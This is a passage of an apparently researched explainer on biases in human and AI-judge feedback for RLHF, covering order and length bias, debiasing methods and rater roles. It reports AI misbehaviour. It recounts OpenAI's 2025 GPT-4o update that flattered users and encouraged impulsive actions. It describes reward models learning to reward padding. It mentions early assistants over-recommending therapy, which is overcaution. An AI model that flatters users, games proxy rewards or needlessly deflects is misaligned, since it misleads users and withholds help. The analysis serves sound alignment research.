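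Across five experiments, participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals acted in ways that would teach it to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. They kept doing this in a later session, after being told that their decisions no longer trained anything. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts were only $1 to $6, so it is unclear whether people would give up larger sums.

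Rejecting unfair offers while training an AI could be strategic, since an AI that has learned to make fair offers may pay better later. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead had participants train an AI that would respond to offers, including the participants' own in a follow-up session. Accepting unfair offers would earn participants money immediately and teach the AI to accept such offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely more on an intuitive sense of fairness than on calculating what would pay best.

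More recently, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) concluded in *Opting In?* that people who know their choices will train an AI change their behaviour only when they engage with information about the training. They let some people decide whether their choices would train an AI and whether to read about how. Most agreed to the training but didn't read the information, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one. But participants chose whether to read the information, so the readers may have cared more about fairness, or about AI, from the start.

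Whether it is a bias to reject offers in order to teach the AI depends on what the developer wants to know. These rejections are misleading as predictions of what people would accept for themselves, but they may be more informative than people's ordinary choices about how they want an AI to behave.

Paid raters know that they are producing feedback, while someone who clicks a thumbs-up button during a conversation may not be thinking about training. Results from the ultimatum game suggest that the two groups may answer differently. If so, a developer who combines their feedback would be mixing judgements about how an AI should behave with reactions to how an answer felt. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments involved ratings of chatbot answers.

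### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Hosking and colleagues cite 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that optimising models for human preferences can make them more sycophantic and less truthful. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which people trusted an AI that affirmed their point of view, and preferred it even when its advice led them to plan less constructive behaviour. The AI also made them more convinced they were right.

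People may also fail to notice an AI's influence on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports an experiment in which an AI that adapted its arguments to a person's context changed more decisions, but people did not rate it noticeably better or worse. A developer would therefore have learned little about its effect from their ratings.

Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to stop it from influencing them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions in a personal matter as reasonable and justified. As the title indicates, a label changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

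On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company saw by 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

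OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and the system learns to flatter users even though their ratings haven't changed.

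OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and no evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

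The trial relied on much the same evidence as the training, including thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people like being agreed with, a model that has learned to agree with them will do well in it. Users who clicked thumbs-up also had no second, more critical reply to compare with the one they were rating.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment rather than an experiment, and the company did not report what would have happened with the new signal alone. It says that each change had looked beneficial individually, that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. So the ratings probably contributed to the problem, but we can't tell how much.

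After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said behavioural problems could now block a release even when user trials looked good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users come to regret the flattery, but not if they keep enjoying it.

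## How biased answers become a wrong reward, and what can be corrected afterwards

The effect of users' ratings on GPT-4o was mixed up with other changes, but a simple formula lets us follow a single bias from the rater's answer to the reward. Suppose that a rater compares two chatbot answers, A and B, and sees A first. The log-odds of preferring A (the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B) are

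r(A) − r(B) + b[z(A) − z(B)] + c

Here r is the reward the developer wants to learn, and z is a surface feature such as length. The number b measures how much raters favour that feature beyond what it adds to quality, and c is the advantage of appearing first. When b and c are both zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

### From a preference for length to a reward for length

If we ignore order for now by setting c to 0, the log-odds are the difference between r(A) + bz(A) and r(B) + bz(B). This is the Bradley–Terry model again with r + bz as the reward, so a learner that leaves out z fits r + bz instead of r. It can predict the raters' answers perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the reward is right.

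Suppose A is better by 0.5 points, B is one unit longer (say, 100 words) and the length bias b is 1. Without the bias, A would win 62% of comparisons. With it, the log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and A wins only 38%. Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. It would pick B about 90% of the time with 25 raters and about 99% of the time with 100.

Training against this reward model favours padding. If every extra 100 words makes an answer 0.3 points worse, the fitted reward still rises by 0.7, because the bonus for length is larger than the loss of quality. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits this effect but doesn't remove the length bonus that causes it.

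In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to AI judges. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with five entirely correct answers in each set, and defined an answer's quality as its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. Some answers also contained authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. Five of the cheaper judges favoured answers with these phrases, and rankings based on their verdicts put only 50% to 80% of the entirely correct answers in the top five. More comparisons did not help, because the rankings converged on the wrong answers.

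### Why random order cancels one bias and not the other

Now suppose that b is 0 and c is 0.4, close to the 0.45 implied by the Swedish study of medical projects. A is still better by 0.5 points. It wins 71% of comparisons when it appears first (log-odds of 0.9) and 52% when it appears second (log-odds of 0.1). If the order is random, A wins 61.8% on average, against 62.2% without bias, so the learner fits a difference of 0.48 instead of 0.5.

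Random order never reverses a preference in this model, but it pulls the shares towards 50%, and pulls them further when the bias is strong. If c were 2, the difference of 0.5 would shrink to 0.21. The shrinkage is also uneven, since a difference of 1, twice as large, would shrink to 0.45, which is more than twice 0.21. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL* that, because of this unevenness, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores generally fits such averages exactly. With c at 0.4, the distortion is too small to matter.

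Randomizing the order of answers doesn't correct a bias toward longer ones, because an answer's length is the same in either position. In their experiment, Xu and colleagues found 61% of the best answers with or without combining verdicts from both orders. Removing the part of each score that correlated with length raised this share to 85%.

### Biases that a swap reveals

A developer can also estimate the order term c instead of averaging it out. Cai and colleagues give each AI judge its own order term and work out when the comparisons determine it. One pair shown in both orders is enough if the comparisons also connect all the answers. Three answers can also be enough. If A appears before B, B before C, and A before C, then adding the log-odds of A over B to those of B over C and subtracting those of A over C gives c, because the rewards cancel.

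The method fails if one model's answers always come first and another's always come second, because a constant bonus for the first model would then explain the data as well as an order bias would.

Cai and colleagues tested their method with 21 AI judges and more than 410,000 judgements on three sets of human preference data. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in the reverse order, a ranking that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the rankings with order terms stayed stable. Separate order terms for each judge matter because judges can have opposite biases. In Xu and colleagues' data, one judge strongly favoured the second answer and another favoured the first.

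These results are about AI judges. Cai and colleagues treat the human choices as the target and assume that these choices have no order effect, so the study doesn't show how well an order term would work for human raters.

Analysts can correct for scale compatibility in a similar way, because they can change the attribute in which people answer. Anderson and Hobbs (2002) analysed trade-offs made by fisheries experts around Lake Erie in *Using a Bayesian Approach to Quantify Scale Compatibility Bias*. They assumed that the ratios between an expert's attribute weights contained random error and an unknown scale compatibility bias, and estimated both from the ratios' logarithms.

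Suppose, for example, that catch size is really twice as important as cost, and that answering in an attribute's units multiplies its weight by 1.5. Answers in units of catch size then imply a ratio of 3, and answers in dollars imply 1.33. On a logarithmic scale, the bias adds a constant to one answer and subtracts it from the other, so averaging the logarithms recovers the true ratio of 2. Half the difference between the logarithms is the logarithm of 1.5, the bias factor. This calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong for both attributes. It would have been impossible with the data from Huber's students, who always filled in the same attribute.

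### What comparisons can't show

The lengths of two answers can't be swapped without changing the answers. In the earlier example, A was 0.5 points better, B was one unit longer and b was 1, so A won 38% of the time. A would win just as often if B were 0.5 points better and b were 0. The comparisons therefore fit equally well whether raters overrate length or the longer answer is better.

Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of comparisons. If we add δz to the reward of every answer and subtract δ from b, no predicted choice changes. On 48 sets of real judgements, they could adjust the rewards to get an equally good fit whatever value they gave b, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The order term doesn't have this problem because the same two answers can appear in either order.

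Statistical software will still report a value for b if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. With the usual prior, the analysis treats the part of the scores that varies with length as bias, which amounts to assuming that quality and length are unrelated.

That assumption held for the embellished answers because Xu and colleagues had built them that way. In a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm when the correlation between quality and length reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

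The problem extends well beyond length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. A customer who picks the better ski trip may want a good trip and choose well, want a bad trip and choose badly, or have no preference and choose out of habit. Even if we knew what the customer would do in every situation, we could not tell which explanation was right.

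Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. An explanation in which people want to do whatever they do is also very short, while a realistic account of human biases is longer because it contains a lot of detail.

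The last part of this argument is informal, since nobody has a complete account of human biases whose length we could measure. The results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But they still show why we can't tell from better statistics alone whether the ski customer's dread of bad slopes is an error.

People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people value and what counts as reasonable. People can't learn these from observation alone. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality.

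### How accurate a model of people has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a wrong assumption about people affects the reward a system infers from watching what they do. They measured the error in the assumed model by its KL divergence from people's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

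In tasks where actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a wheel, a system can provably get a person's reward badly wrong even when its model of their behaviour is almost exactly right. Whatever actions the system has observed, one can invent a person who fits the model this closely but for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half of the largest possible error. The proof changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, which a real bias is unlikely to do.

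Their second theorem rules out such cases. It assumes, roughly, that an action that has become less attractive as some reward rises doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/m) × average KL divergence

where m is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. A better model of people therefore gives a better guarantee about the reward.

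The guarantee can hold even when the learned ranking is wrong. In the length example, the learner fits a difference of −0.5 instead of 0.5, so it ranks the wrong answer higher, with a squared error of 1. If we know that the difference lies between those two values, m is at most about 0.235 and the divergence is about 0.122, so the theorem's limit on the squared error is at least about 1.04, which allows this error.

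Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simple games. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad whose position the system had to infer. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the researchers gradually replaced a model of near-perfect piloting with one that imitated the players, the inferred position became more accurate. They saw no sign that a small modelling error caused a large error in the inferred position, though the system had only one number to infer.

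In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied larger modelling errors by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion, and comparing different assumptions about them. Treating a biased person as merely noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model does, could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their reward. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better.

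Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the system knows the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the manoeuvre revealed almost nothing about the driver's preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so the driver's behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify the preferences.

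In randomly generated tasks, every bias in the study except loss aversion was more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. That exception matters here because loss aversion is one possible cause of negativity. The study used only simulated people, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting a bias requires a precise model of it.

### Correcting stated values with a theory of the bias

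Decision analysts have long used models of bias to correct people's answers. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) developed corrections for two ways of measuring how much people value an outcome. In one, people state which sure outcome would be as good as a gamble, and in the other, they state which chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome. The two methods give different values, although in theory they should give the same ones.

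Suppose that someone says an 80% chance of $100 is as good as $50 for certain. If we take the answer at face value, $50 is worth 80% as much to this person as $100. But the person may regard the $50 as already theirs and count losing it twice as heavily as an equal gain. Let u be the value of $50 as a share of the value of $100. The answer then means that

0.8 × (1 − u) = 2 × 0.2 × u

which gives u = 0.67. This leaves out another part of prospect theory, the tendency to treat small chances as larger and large chances as smaller than they are.

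In an experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrected values when analysts can't resolve the contradictions with respondents. Agreement between the methods supports the correction but doesn't prove the corrected values are right. If the person in the example isn't loss averse, the original 0.80 was correct and the correction introduced an error.

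### Pairs that isolate a feature

A developer can measure b for an AI judge or a human rater by asking them to compare a shorter and a longer version of the same content. If the longer version is no better, the rewards cancel and the log-odds contain only b and the order effect. Xu and colleagues collected 20,880 verdicts on such pairs from four AI judges. The data determined b when they set the quality of both versions equal in their statistical model, but the same verdicts contained no information about b when they allowed the quality to differ.

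This solution assumes that the extra words add nothing. A value of b from one kind of padding may also be wrong for another. GPT-4o-mini always preferred an elaborated answer to a plain one with the same content, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler.

A few trusted labels can help a developer decide whether to correct for length. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if it didn't reduce agreement with these labels. With at least 10 labels, they never applied a harmful correction in their tests. But even with 40, they applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

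Another approach, counterfactual data augmentation, adds new comparisons to the training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took pairs in which neither answer had it and used a language model to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one.

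One study found that reward models exaggerated weak patterns in their training data. In test pairs that differed mainly in one feature, more of that feature correlated with slightly lower human preference (−0.12 on average) but with higher scores from the reward model (+0.36). Some of a reward model's bias can therefore arise during training, even if the raters have little of it.

After the new training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

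Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did. The method makes this likely because the answer with the added feature always loses in the new pairs, which pushes the fitted b down even if it is already zero or negative. Only the rest of the training data limits how far it falls.

Success was also judged by the majority preference of three people. People chose the sycophantic answers about half of the time, so a reward model that matched their choices perfectly would do the same. Matching human choices can remove a bias that the reward model added, but not one that the raters share.

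### Giving suspect answers less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct the raters' own biases. They let β vary from one answer to the next instead of fixing it at 1. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula

β = σ(k(θ − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

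turns this estimate into a value between 0 and 1. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. This makes β close to a switch, with a value of 0.95 when D is 0.3, 0.5 when D is 0.4, and 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The reward model then learns by minimising −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The strength with which a label pushes Δ upwards is the size of the gradient:

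β(1 − σ(βΔ))

When the reward model scores both answers equally, the push is 0.5 for a trusted label with β = 1 and 0.025, a twentieth as much, for a suspect label with β = 0.05.

However, the push from a suspect label also fades more slowly as Δ grows. When the chosen answer is already 5 points ahead, a trusted label pushes with a strength of only 0.007, because the model has learned it, while the suspect label still pushes with a strength of 0.022. Lowering β is therefore different from giving the label less weight. If the developer kept β at 1 and multiplied the loss by 0.05, the push would be 0.0003.

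Suppose three raters make a biased choice on a question and one makes a sound choice. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. Fixing β at 0.1 widens the gap to 11 points, because a smaller β requires a larger score difference to predict the same three-to-one split. If β is 1 for the sound choice and 0.05 for each biased one, the model scores the sound answer about 2.4 points higher.

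Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to elicit 29 biases. They paired the least biased option on each question with the most biased one and, instead of using human raters, generated labels that usually preferred the most biased option. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a language model against it. The table shows how often the language model picked the less biased option on new questions. Before any training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

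| Biased labels for each sound label | β fixed at 1 | Variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, other fixed values of β and random values also gave scores of about 2%. The calculation above predicts this, because none of these values favours the sound choice over the biased ones. Training with variable β had no significant effect on a separate test of truthfulness. In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, variable β again did far better than fixed β (49.2% against 9–10%), but its advantage over the untrained model was not significant.

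The judge has to assess the rater's choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based β only on how likely the situation was to provoke a bias, sound and biased choices on the same question got the same weight, so the biased majority still outweighed the sound choices. Accuracy in the smaller experiment was 9.4%, no better than with fixed β.

The method also depends on the judge's accuracy. In the main experiment, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over fixed β for each of the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time. For the four biases on which the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. A judge that shares a bias with the raters would be of little use against it, and AI judges are known to favour longer answers, as human raters do.

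The procedure also uses trusted answers before training starts. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They chose the k and θ that best separated sound answers from biased ones on questions with known answers. Questions about taste or values may have no known answers to calibrate against.

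Even with a perfect judge, the method treats bias only as a reason to distrust a choice. It doesn't model how the bias distorted the choice, so it can't recover the rater's underlying preference and needs some sound answers to learn from. If every rater makes the same biased choice, the reward model will still learn to favour that choice, only more slowly.

Horter and colleagues recognise that letting an AI decide which preferences to discount risks paternalism, but reply that they discount preferences only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is strong for logical errors, such as judging "a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "a bank teller", but much weaker for loss aversion, which may not be a mistake. A rater told that the AI had discounted their answer could accept the correction of a logical error, but could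 reasonably object if the answer reflected loss aversion.

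## Designing the feedback task

Developers need to decide whose values raters' answers should express before they can say which influences on those answers are biases. Suppose an AI judge gives a rater's answer less weight because the answer reflects loss aversion. The rater can fairly object if the developer wanted to know what the rater values, but not if the rater's job was to apply company policy.

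### Whose values raters express

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can have. Under extension, raters stand in for the designers and judge cases the designers have no time to judge, so a designer who thinks an answer is wrong can overrule it. Under evidence, raters tell the designers something the designers don't know, either about a fact (whether a dose is safe) or about a community's views (whether most people find a joke offensive). Under authority, raters make the decision, and it counts because of who they are, as a legislature's vote does, whether or not anyone can show that it is correct.

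Coyne argues that a group of raters can acquire an authority that a single rater lacks if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to respect their answers. One objection is that developers remain in charge because they write the questions and pay the raters. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then let them work without interfering, but this reply applies only to developers who do the same with their raters.

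| Role | Suitable raters | Teaching them the right answers | Agreement as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Only where the answer is already known | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | No |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | No |

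Coyne explicitly rules out training by worked examples only for raters in the authority role, because it suppresses the independence that gives them their standing. The other entries in that column follow from the purpose of each role. Training and a display of values suited the ski-trip students, who were extending a company's judgement, but would not suit raters whose own values the developer wants to learn. Teaching raters how the interface works and giving them an unweighted list of things to consider are compatible with every role, though the list can still steer people.

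InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne reports that they screened applicants by how often the applicants agreed with the researchers' own judgements, with a soft cutoff at 75%.

Screening raters by their agreement with the researchers is sensible when the goal is to extend the researchers' judgments to more data, but it would distort a survey of public opinion. Suppose that 60% of applicants agree with the researchers on 80% of questions, and the other 40% agree on 70%. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 test questions, about 80% of the majority will pass but only 42% of the minority. The minority's share then falls from 40% of applicants to 26% of raters.

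Designers may disagree among themselves about the judgements they want raters to apply. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which the researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small set of language tasks. Their agreement with hired raters was 38% on one task and 46% on another. Designers who disagree need to settle their differences before they screen raters.

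Coyne also warns against mixing roles by accident. OpenAI's instructions asked raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to go by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Different raters may then answer different questions, and the resulting disagreement looks like noise. Coyne proposes asking about each quality separately and choosing a role for each. Designers can decide on a chatbot's tone and have raters extend that decision. Raters should provide evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, and have authority over whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy.

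### How much written principles settle

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much raters would still have to decide if a developer wrote down detailed principles. They applied 21 principles, which another project had gathered from the public, to two datasets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF. For each comparison, GPT-4o judged which of the two answers each principle favoured, if either.

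In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. The list doesn't rank the principles, so the rater has to decide which takes priority. In the other pairs, either all the principles that applied favoured the same answer or none favoured either. When they all favoured the same answer, raters still picked the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

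Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. Neither dataset came with a complete list of guiding principles, so there is no reason to think the raters were trying to follow these 21. A single principle also counts as a consensus if the other 20 are neutral. And the result depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When GPT-4o compared the answers in Anthropic's dataset, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so 15.6% of the time.

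Better drafting won't remove conflicts between principles. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer response pairs undecided but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific does the reverse. A developer can still find out how raters resolve these conflicts by counting how often they side with each of two principles when the two clash, then using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a score to each principle. If raters side with helpfulness in 73% of its conflicts with avoiding harm, helpfulness scores about one point higher. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) concludes that helpfulness can take priority in practice even if no official document ranks it first.

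### Ratings or comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same answers lead to the same preferences. Raters scored a small language model's answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, raters compared the answers in pairs and could call them equal. To turn the scores into preferences, the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

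| Result for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Equal in both formats | 13.3% |
| Equal in one format only | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but most of those disagreements involved a tie in one format, which a seven-point scale easily produces. Outright reversals were much rarer.

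Ordinary disagreement between raters could account for much of the rest. The researchers found 62.7% agreement between one rater's comparisons and the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal. Scoring the two formats against each other the same way gives 63.1%. Changing the format therefore seems to have mattered about as much as changing the rater, although the two figures may involve different numbers of raters per answer.

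The study also leaves open which qualities each format favours. In their summary, Bansal and colleagues say that raters gave dense answers higher scores but preferred accurate ones in comparisons. But in one of their detailed examples, the dense answer got the lower score and won the comparison.

The format of the final test also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human raters compared the picks with answers from a reference model, the ratings model's picks won 39.2% of the time and the comparisons model's picks won 45.1%, while random picks won 33.9%. When people scored the answers instead, the ratings model gained 5 percentage points over random picks and the comparisons model gained 4.3, so the advantage of comparisons disappeared. A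 developer who trains on comparisons should therefore also test with ratings.

Two more recent studies tested AI judges, so their results don't show what people would do. *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, found that AI judges matched human preferences better when they saw two answers together than when they scored one at a time, by up to 18 percentage points. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 10 bunched between 5 and 7 unless the instructions discouraged this. Comparisons don't need a shared scale, but they took 32,000 calls to the judge, compared with 2,400 for scores.

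### A theoretical case for comparisons

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a system that learns from a fixed set of human judgements which action is best in each situation. It assumes that ratings distort the true reward r without changing the order of the options on average. In the paper's example, the average rating is r². Two options worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03.

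If the data cover every option equally, the system's loss under this distortion can fall as slowly as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings. If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss falls at least as fast as about 1/√n. Collecting 16 times as many ratings would halve the loss at the first rate and quarter it at the second.

Ratings work worst when some options have very few of them and noise sometimes produces extreme scores. A standard cautious algorithm marks down options with few ratings, but it can't mark them down by the right amount without knowing how the noise is distributed. Ji and colleagues prove that, however large the dataset, there are problems in which this algorithm loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible reward.

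The result depends on an unequal assumption, which Ji and colleagues state openly. Ratings are biased, while comparisons contain only the mild random error of the Bradley–Terry model. When they gave comparisons the same distortion, the advantage vanished. For a choice between two options with rewards from 0 to 1, and ordinary noise of variance σ² in the ratings, they proved that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²

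With a variance of 1, ratings need less than a quarter as many samples, because a score carries more information than a choice.

Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are less biased when they compare options than when they rate them. That doesn't hold for every bias, since the students in Huber's study showed more negativity when choosing than when rating. The theory also leaves out any bias that makes a worse option look better on average, such as a strong preference for longer responses, and neither comparisons nor ratings would protect a system from that kind of bias.

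Developers can use more than one format. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines comparisons with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can be cheaper to collect. If raters have already preferred answer A to answer B, a thumbs-up for B is evidence that A is good too, whereas without the comparison it provides no information about A.

### Matching without a visible target

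Some questions about an AI system involve numerical trade-offs, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one accident. Matching, in which people fill in the number that makes two options equally good, can reveal these trade-offs, but it gives too much weight to the attribute they fill in.

In *Bi-Matching*, Delquié (1997) had people adjust both attributes at once until the options were equally good, so that neither attribute alone served as the answer. Across four experiments, the resulting trade-offs fell between those from matching on the more important attribute and those from matching on the less important one, but closer to the former. Choice gave the more important attribute even more weight. The intermediate trade-offs would be expected if bi-matching weakens scale compatibility, but a value between two biased answers isn't necessarily right. Bi-matching also seemed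 to produce less random error than ordinary matching.

A series of choices can also locate the point at which a person values two options equally. In *The role of non-transparent matching methods in avoiding preference reversals*, Sánchez Martínez, Pinto Prades and colleagues studied this with 250 students at the University of Murcia. The students imagined that they would die within days without treatment. One treatment offered a 95% chance of surviving in poor health, and another offered a 30% chance of surviving in much better health.

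Students chose between the treatments and also valued each one by comparing it with a treatment that gave full health with probability p and otherwise led to death. A student who prefers the treatment being valued when p is 60%, but not when p is 70%, values it at between 60% and 70%. Three groups could easily see that the questions were narrowing down a value. For the other two groups, the researchers mixed questions about four treatments so that each question looked like a separate choice. The table shows how many students preferred the treatment with the better chance of survival, across two such pairs of treatments, in the last of three rounds.

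| Order of the valuation questions | When choosing | When valuing |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the range each time | 50% | 68% |
| Jumping between the ends of the range | 55% | 71% |
| All in one list | 50% | 74% |
| Halving the range, four treatments mixed | 46% | 50% |
| All in random order | 52% | 58% |

The gap was widest when the questions came in a single list and nearly disappeared when they were mixed. This supports an earlier hypothesis that people weigh attributes differently when trying to make options equal than when trying to tell them apart. Hiding the goal makes each question an ordinary choice again. But agreement with choice doesn't prove accuracy, and Sánchez Martínez and colleagues say they don't know how much prominence still biases both.

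Random order also allowed students to contradict themselves across the 36 valuation questions in each round. Contradictory answers left 21 of 50 students without a usable value for one pair in the first round, and 7 in the third. Halving the range after each answer, with the treatments mixed, avoids contradictions because each question depends on the earlier answers.

### Separate questions for separate qualities

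Coyne's proposal to ask about each quality separately has precedents. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on systems that handle both images and text, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering safety. An answer that does nothing to solve the problem gets a 0, even if it avoids harm.

Collecting separate data for each quality lets developers change the balance between qualities later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

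Telling raters to ignore a quality may not work, as the halo effect among Hosking's raters showed. Assigning each quality to different raters would at least prevent one person's judgment of safety from affecting that person's helpfulness score.

The order of the questions matters if the same rater answers all of them. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a test of synthetic speech in Indian languages, raters first made an overall choice that they could not change, then judged six specific qualities. This order keeps the list of qualities from influencing the overall choice, but it leaves the later judgements open to bias, because a rater who has committed to one voice may find reasons for that choice in all six qualities.

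### Breaking answers into claims

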